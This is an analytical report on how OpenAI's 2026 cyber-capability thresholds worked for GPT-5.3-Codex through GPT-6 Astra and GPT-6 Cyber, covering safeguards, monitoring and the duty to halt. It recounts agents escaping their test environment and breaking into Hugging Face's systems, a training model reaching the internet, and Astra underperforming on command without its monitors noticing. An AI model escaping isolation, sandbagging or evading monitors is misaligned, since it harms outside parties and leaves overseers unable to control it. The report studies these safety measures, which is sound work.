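OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a developer documentation page, acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected the measures to affect only a very small portion of traffic. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone, so it planned to judge most requests individually instead of restricting whole accounts.

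Users soon complained. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one accused the company of locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity" and requiring identification to let them back in. The same user quoted a notice in which OpenAI said it planned to tell people within its products when it had rerouted them, so some users had evidently received a different model without being told.

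In another discussion, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber noticed on February 12 that the model had become slower and seemed different. The subscriber's logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. Access later returned. The logs are good evidence of the switch but not of its cause, since a technical fault would have looked the same.

Complaints continued after the first weeks. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collected user reports from Codex's public issue tracker. In April, one user reported a flag during routine work on their own program's interface, without any security-related prompts. Another said a flag had disrupted an entry in a machine-learning competition. Vaughan reported that OpenAI's staff thanked a user for the report and said it would help them tune the classifier.

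These reports come from the users themselves, and people who were never flagged had no reason to write one. Together with OpenAI's acknowledgement, the reports make it very likely that the company restricted some legitimate users, but they don't show how many. Working that out would require the share of restricted accounts that OpenAI later found to be harmless, which it hasn't published.

Ordinary programmers faced an interruption and perhaps an identity check. The disruption was greater for security professionals, because their normal work resembles an attack and they might need the model urgently during an incident. Anonymous researchers may be unwilling to verify their identity. Trusted Access reduces these problems, but it also creates a target for attackers, and OpenAI accepted that a malicious user might pass the vetting.

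### Whether High also required protection against the model itself

A separate dispute concerned safeguards that OpenAI did not apply. Before large-scale internal use of any model with High cyber capability, OpenAI's framework required safeguards meant to stop the model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or copying itself elsewhere.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The allegation had potential legal consequences because SB 53, a California law that took effect in January, requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Violations can lead to fines, potentially of millions of dollars.

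OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It described the framework's wording as ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability came with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from proxy tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

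The critics have the better case on the wording. AI Lab Watch had read the requirement the same way in April 2025, long before anyone had a reason to use that reading against this model. OpenAI acknowledged that the text could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. OpenAI may sincerely have intended a narrower rule, which would be sensible because a model that can't pursue a plan for long is much less likely to succeed at sabotage. But the company announced its interpretation in the same report it used to justify the release.

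OpenAI's reasoning was also inconsistent. It had no definitive test for cyber capability, so it assumed that the model might be dangerous. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on the lack of evidence of danger, even though it wrote in the same report's cybersecurity chapter that the range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI needed to explain why "cannot rule out" justified safeguards against misuse but not against the model itself.

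As partial protection, OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, and it took the results as a sign that the model had little tendency to misbehave. But OpenAI reviewed activity only after it occurred, and conceded that this was not adequate to prevent harm to the standard a formal case for internal safeguards would require.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who pointed out that those models clearly could work independently for long periods. They were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so this doesn't prove that it could do the same, but it does show how quickly an exemption based on a missing ability can stop applying.

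### Three policies for a crossing

In February, OpenAI chose to **treat the capability as reached**. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections, which are aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed them. This policy protects the public while the evidence is still uncertain, and it gives the company practice in running safeguards before it knows it needs them. It also removes the temptation to keep testing until some result justifies a release.

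A mistaken warning can do more harm than wrongly flagging users. In August, OpenAI said that the stronger security it had introduced for developing its newest models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026). Those measures were much more demanding than February's because they were for a possibly Critical model, but they show how much money and time a mistaken warning could waste at that level.

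A precaution can also turn into a statement of fact as people repeat it. Nolan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to *hit* High, although OpenAI said in its report only that it couldn't rule this out. Vaughan likewise wrote that the designation means the model can remove existing bottlenecks. If OpenAI later finds that the model was harmless, as it did with GPT-5 in biology, people who heard the stronger version may trust the next warning less.

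The law may discourage this policy too. If treating a model as High brings binding duties, a company has a reason to avoid the label when the evidence is unclear. Regulators could reduce that problem by tying the duties to the test results instead of the company's choice of label.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to prompt deeper testing first. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Testing first avoids heavily restricting a model that fails a more realistic test. It works best when the second test is much better than the first and the model stays unreleased, or under precautions, until the results arrive. Google met the second condition by keeping its precautions in place.

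Deeper testing of GPT-5.3-Codex wouldn't have settled the question quickly. Irregular's results suggested a false alarm, but CAISI's suggested the opposite. A trial with human attackers might have resolved the conflict, but the biology trial shows how long that can take. Delaying the release until then would have hurt OpenAI and its customers far more than the safeguards did, while releasing the model without safeguards in the meantime would have exposed everyone else to the risk.

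**Intermediate levels** would let a developer respond in proportion to the evidence. A model that crossed one threshold might get extra monitoring, and one that crossed all three might also require identity checks for advanced use. This could have helped with GPT-5.2-Codex, which fell just short on CVE-Bench, because a small difference in a noisy score would have led to only a small difference in treatment.

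Adding levels is difficult because each one needs its own definition and pass marks, and developers have already struggled with the existing ones. OpenAI had already dropped its "medium" level for lack of use. More levels also give a company more chances to choose the one whose obligations suit it.

Adjusting the response to a crossed threshold is easier than defining more capability levels. OpenAI already partly does this. Logged-in users get the advanced functions by default, and only those who frequently use the riskier ones have to verify their identity. Vaughan reported that in April OpenAI added a more permissive version of GPT-5.4 for vetted security researchers. With this approach, a developer can start monitoring everyone after a single early warning and apply the tightest restrictions only to accounts whose behaviour gives some reason for them.

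That combination would have suited GPT-5.3-Codex better than either full restriction or waiting for proof. The evidence justified acting in February but was too weak to justify treating every flagged programmer as a likely attacker. OpenAI moved in this direction within a month by ending the rerouting, which it could do without claiming that the model had become less dangerous.

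## Checking the warning against later evidence

Later events can resolve some questions the February tests left open. To judge how well a canary threshold worked, a developer needs to know whether the dangerous capability appeared, in which model, how long after the warning, and whether anyone used that time to prepare.

| What happens later | Grade |
|---|---|
| The model that crossed turns out to have the capability | Correct, but with no notice before the model existed |
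| A later model has it, and safeguards are ready | Useful early warning |
| A later model has it before safeguards are ready | Too late, or the developer wasted the time |
| No model has it for years | False alarm |
| A model has it without crossing | Miss |

A warning shouldn't get much credit just for coming true. Models improve every few months, so almost any warning will eventually come true. A warning about GPT-5 in August 2025 would have too, and it would have given more notice. Later evidence can show that the February warning wasn't years too early, but it can't show that OpenAI was right to clear GPT-5.2-Codex seven weeks earlier.

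### The months after February

Some of the first evidence came from UK AISI's 32-step corporate attack, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by May, when it previewed a security version of the model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. So within about three months of the warning, OpenAI was selling a model that could sometimes complete a long attack. But two successes in ten is far from dependable automation, and the test used a simulated network rather than a defended company network.

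Irregular's test results can be compared over a longer period because the company has used the same three kinds of single task and the same type of multi-stage scenario since February. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds results for two later models.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage scenarios, average success | 0% | 11% | 27% | 59% |
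| Scenarios solved at least once | None | 5 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 73% | 85% | 100% |
| Network attacks | 86% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 48% | 51% | 52% |

The set of scenarios changed slightly and the supporting software may have too, but the rise on long operations is too large for either to explain easily. The warning came one month before the capability if occasionally solving some scenarios counts as having it, and seven months before if a model has to succeed more often than it fails.

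Models haven't improved at all at evading detection. OpenAI says severe attacks require consistency partly because they have to avoid detection, so this is the best evidence that part of what it feared in February had not happened by September.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit, and the attack was not part of their task. More than 30 hours passed between the escape and the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

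This attack comes closer to OpenAI's first route to High than any test on an emulated network does. The target was a working business, and the agents operated for more than a day without human direction. How fully the attack meets the definition depends on whether Hugging Face was "reasonably hardened". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, which suggests that Hugging Face wasn't unusually careless.

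This evidence supports the timing of the warning, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, the February model, was High, because later and stronger models did these things. Axios described the model that broke into Hugging Face as unreleased, while The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, attributed the summer's break-ins to OpenAI's 5.6 models. In September, OpenAI still called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model it had "treated as" High.

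OpenAI could learn more by running the newer tests on GPT-5.3-Codex. One candidate is FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them. If GPT-5.3-Codex solved nearly as many, the case that it was already High would be much stronger. If it solved almost none, the February warning would look like an early false alarm.

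### Whether OpenAI used the time

OpenAI used the notice mostly to guard against misuse by its customers. By its own account, it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that detect signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, and it trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. On one set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI built such sets from attacks designed to defeat earlier models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

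The first serious incident came from inside the company, where OpenAI had prepared less. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that before July, its monitoring didn't cover all training and other internal runs in which models used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the safeguards for OpenAI's public products were also off during the test. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

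The testers had a reason to switch them off, since refusals hide a model's real ability. But doing so leaves isolation and monitoring as the main protection against accidents, and both have to be good enough for a model whose abilities the testers don't yet know. In this case, the test itself harmed an outsider.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have left staff more than 30 hours to stop them. A replay is an easy test, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. But in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the system flagged the new breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

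This kind of monitoring was therefore feasible, and the canary gave OpenAI a useful five months' warning that it might need it. OpenAI acted on only part of that warning. In February the company had taken the position that its framework didn't yet require the safeguards against GPT-5.3-Codex itself. If it had extended its monitoring then as a precaution, it might well have caught the July agents in time.

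### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

At the Critical level, OpenAI first gave a warning and later made a finding about the same model. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A model that does either would also meet the High definition, so a finding that a model is Critical is the strongest available confirmation that the High capability exists.

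In July, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It had ruled out Critical mainly because of exercises involving Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but OpenAI said it didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

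This was a better basis for ruling out a capability than the three High tests. Breaking into a well-defended browser is very close to what the first route describes, so a model that can't do it with enough time and good tools probably falls short of that route. Failing to do so is weaker evidence against the second route. If CyberScoop's account is right, models from the same family broke into Hugging Face soon afterwards without anyone giving them even the broad goal. Whether that came near Critical depends on how well defended the target was and how new the strategy was. On August 7, after the incident, OpenAI still placed Sol at High.

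OpenAI announced that day that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on test results from the previous few days and the opinions of experts. The announcement came only 29 days after OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6. Twenty-five days after the warning, on September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

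#### A perfect score and a test for memorised answers

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets V8's code, a description of the flaw and the official fix. It has five attempts and earns credit for each stage it completes toward making V8 run code of the model's choosing.

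OpenAI doubted the score, for good reason. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Knowing old flaws is useful to an attacker, but it isn't the skill the Critical definition describes.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 percent on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 percent, according to the table of OpenAI's results in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. They scored 100 and 78.5 percent respectively on the older set. Memory may not explain the whole drop. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes the results on them as rates of full success, whereas ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress.

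The newer test gave a lower score but stronger evidence. The two models' scores on it differed by a factor of more than three, while the older test had left no room above Astra's score. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't have memorised them from a published account.

#### Expert review

The most persuasive evidence came from exercises against current versions of widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

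Astra took 29 hours to build a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they had Astra adapt its work to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the core of an operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

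These exercises tested almost exactly what Sol had failed to do, so they can explain the change in verdict, which a benchmark score can't. They still don't test every part of the definition.

| Part of the Critical definition | Evidence about Astra | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws | Complete exploits for a browser and an operating-system kernel | Very little |
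| "Many" hardened critical systems | Two products in OpenAI's exercises and several more in Irregular's | Whether these are enough, and hardened enough |
| No human intervention | Experts gave no technical ideas | They did tell Astra to adapt its first browser exploit |
| New attack from a broad goal | 59% average success on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | Whether any of the strategies were new |

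Irregular's results give weaker support for the word "many" than OpenAI's summary of Astra implies. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, two and a half times as many as Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and a mobile phone. But it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven challenges in Elite, the hardest group. In the browser case, Irregular had switched off the protective layer that would normally contain such an attack.

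Both sets of results can be right. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI allowed web searches. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than the framework's "hardened". But OpenAI showed only that Astra could defeat two well-defended products, a browser and an operating system, and inferred that it could defeat many others. That inference is reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily scrutinised software.

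Irregular's difficulty ratings were also a poor guide to what the models could do. Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges but 30 percent of the medium ones. A canary that assumes models will pass easy tasks before hard ones could therefore trigger late.

The finding doesn't appear to have come from a preset score. The Astra system card gives a pass mark for each biology test of Critical capability, partly informed by a survey of 14 outside experts, but its cybersecurity chapter describes results without stating pass marks. OpenAI had also retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests behind the February warning, because models now scored too high for them to be informative. By September the company was relying on expert judgement about real attacks,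 supported by benchmarks.

### Flaws found in real software

The next model provided much more evidence of this kind. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security work, to a small group of approved customers and rated it Critical. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious Firefox flaws and develop exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws. CNA reports that OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed fixes.

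The benchmark results were less dramatic. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4 percent for Astra. GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5 percent five months earlier, in June, but that score probably isn't comparable because OpenAI later moved to a revised version of the test that keeps the model offline.

Using the same supporting software as GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for 166 Linux flaws, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber's total was 5.7 times as high, but its score on the ExploitGym benchmark was only 1.6 times Sol's. A developer watching only the benchmark average would have underestimated the change for Linux, because an average over several kinds of software can hide a very large improvement on one of them.

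#### Better evidence of the capability

Confirmed discoveries of software flaws have three advantages over benchmark scores. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. Finding one also demonstrates the dangerous skill directly, rather than through a puzzle meant to resemble it. And the software's maker can check the claim. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, who confirmed that the model found unknown high-severity flaws even after several earlier generations of AI models had helped to harden the browser.

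That confirmation covers the flaws but not all of OpenAI's account of how it found them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is still limited. Astra's supervised exercises produced far fewer exploits, but they are better evidence that a model can work without human help, as the Critical definition requires.

A count of flaws is also hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into finding them. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. If that covers all the work, it is a small sum for a state agency and within reach of a successful criminal group. But without the same figure for earlier models, it doesn't show how much cheaper the work has become.

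Comparing models over time is also difficult because each discovery leads to a fix. If a future model finds only 40 serious flaws in Firefox, it could be less capable than GPT-6 Cyber, or it could be just as capable but have fewer flaws left to find. Developers still need a benchmark to track progress because it doesn't change in this way.

A lack of discoveries is weak evidence that a model isn't dangerous. Eighty-one confirmed flaws show that a model can find flaws in Firefox, but finding none in a week could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers chose badly or that the program was unusually sound.

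#### Late evidence as a warning

The main problem with waiting for discoveries is delay. A model that breaks a hardened browser already has the dangerous ability. Publication comes later still, because software makers need time to fix the flaw before anyone describes it. If OpenAI had waited for a complete exploit before strengthening its controls on Astra, it would have had no advance warning.

Discoveries in less protected software could give earlier notice. In February, CAISI's experts used GPT-5.3-Codex to find unknown bugs in real programs. In hindsight, this was one of the better early signs, about seven months before Astra's browser exploit. A developer could build a series of real targets, from neglected programs to heavily defended ones, and treat success on the less defended targets as a canary for the more heavily defended ones. FrontierCyber already comes close to this, and its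 unsolved Elite group could still provide a warning about models beyond Astra.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench works similarly, with 22 targets in the kinds of software that confine its own models. All but one involve flaws that were unknown when OpenAI built the test. Astra broke 10 of the targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. The test directly measures how quickly OpenAI's models are becoming able to break through the first layer of its own defences.

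Tests like these are also more dangerous than puzzles. They produce working exploits for software people are using, and they give capable models practice at the kind of escape that led to the Hugging Face incident. They need stronger isolation than CVE-Bench did.

### The instruction to halt

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a milder requirement, to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's conduct was closer to what Axios described.

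| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, after the break-in | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then restored some under tighter controls |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical and paused work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules |
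| August 18 | Still held back its largest planned training run and many smaller jobs, while others continued |
| August 28 | Started the large run under new safety requirements |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra was Critical |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with restricted access to its advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra in August. It can argue that it didn't have to, because the duty to halt applied to a model that had *reached* Critical, and by the time it made that finding, it believed its safeguards were sufficient. The word "specified" also supports its case, since a company can write down the necessary safeguards much faster than it can install them.

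The counterargument is that OpenAI's own policy in February was to treat "cannot rule out" as reason enough to apply the full High safeguards. The same presumption would have meant a halt from August 7 until OpenAI had specified the Critical safeguards. Instead, it stopped the work it considered insecure and continued the rest. That is a sensible way to reduce risk, but it depends on the company's own judgment of which work is secure, and that judgment had proved wrong just weeks earlier. OpenAI also started the large training run, meant for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced the Critical finding.

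The partial pause still caused delay, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Some of the delay would have happened without a canary, because the two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's broadest halt came later, in response to an escape rather than a capability threshold. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the model in training reached the internet on September 20. The escape led the company to stop more work than a test result had, even though that result had reached the level where the framework called for a halt.

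### The unfinished revision

OpenAI said on August 18 that it would revise the framework. It had apparently not published a replacement by the end of November, so there is no new text on indicators to compare with the old one. The company has released parts of its new approach separately.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at three points: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model has to pass one review before moving to the next stage. Reviewing models earlier fixes a weakness that became clear in July, because a review just before release comes too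 late for a model that can do damage during training.

Regular reviews still need a warning threshold, because the reviewers have to decide how dangerous the model is, and that is becoming harder. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests and hide it, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI has mainly seen such evasion when it asked for it, but the result makes a low score from a model like Astra less reassuring than the same score from GPT-5.3-Codex.

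On November 30, OpenAI's leaders called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested placing models on a common scale using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations.

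Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and developers can track it throughout training instead of waiting for a finished model. It might have warned of Astra earlier than a test of browser exploits did. But like other general measures, it might not reflect the effect of extra security training of the kind GPT-6 Cyber received, so developers would still need the cyber tests.
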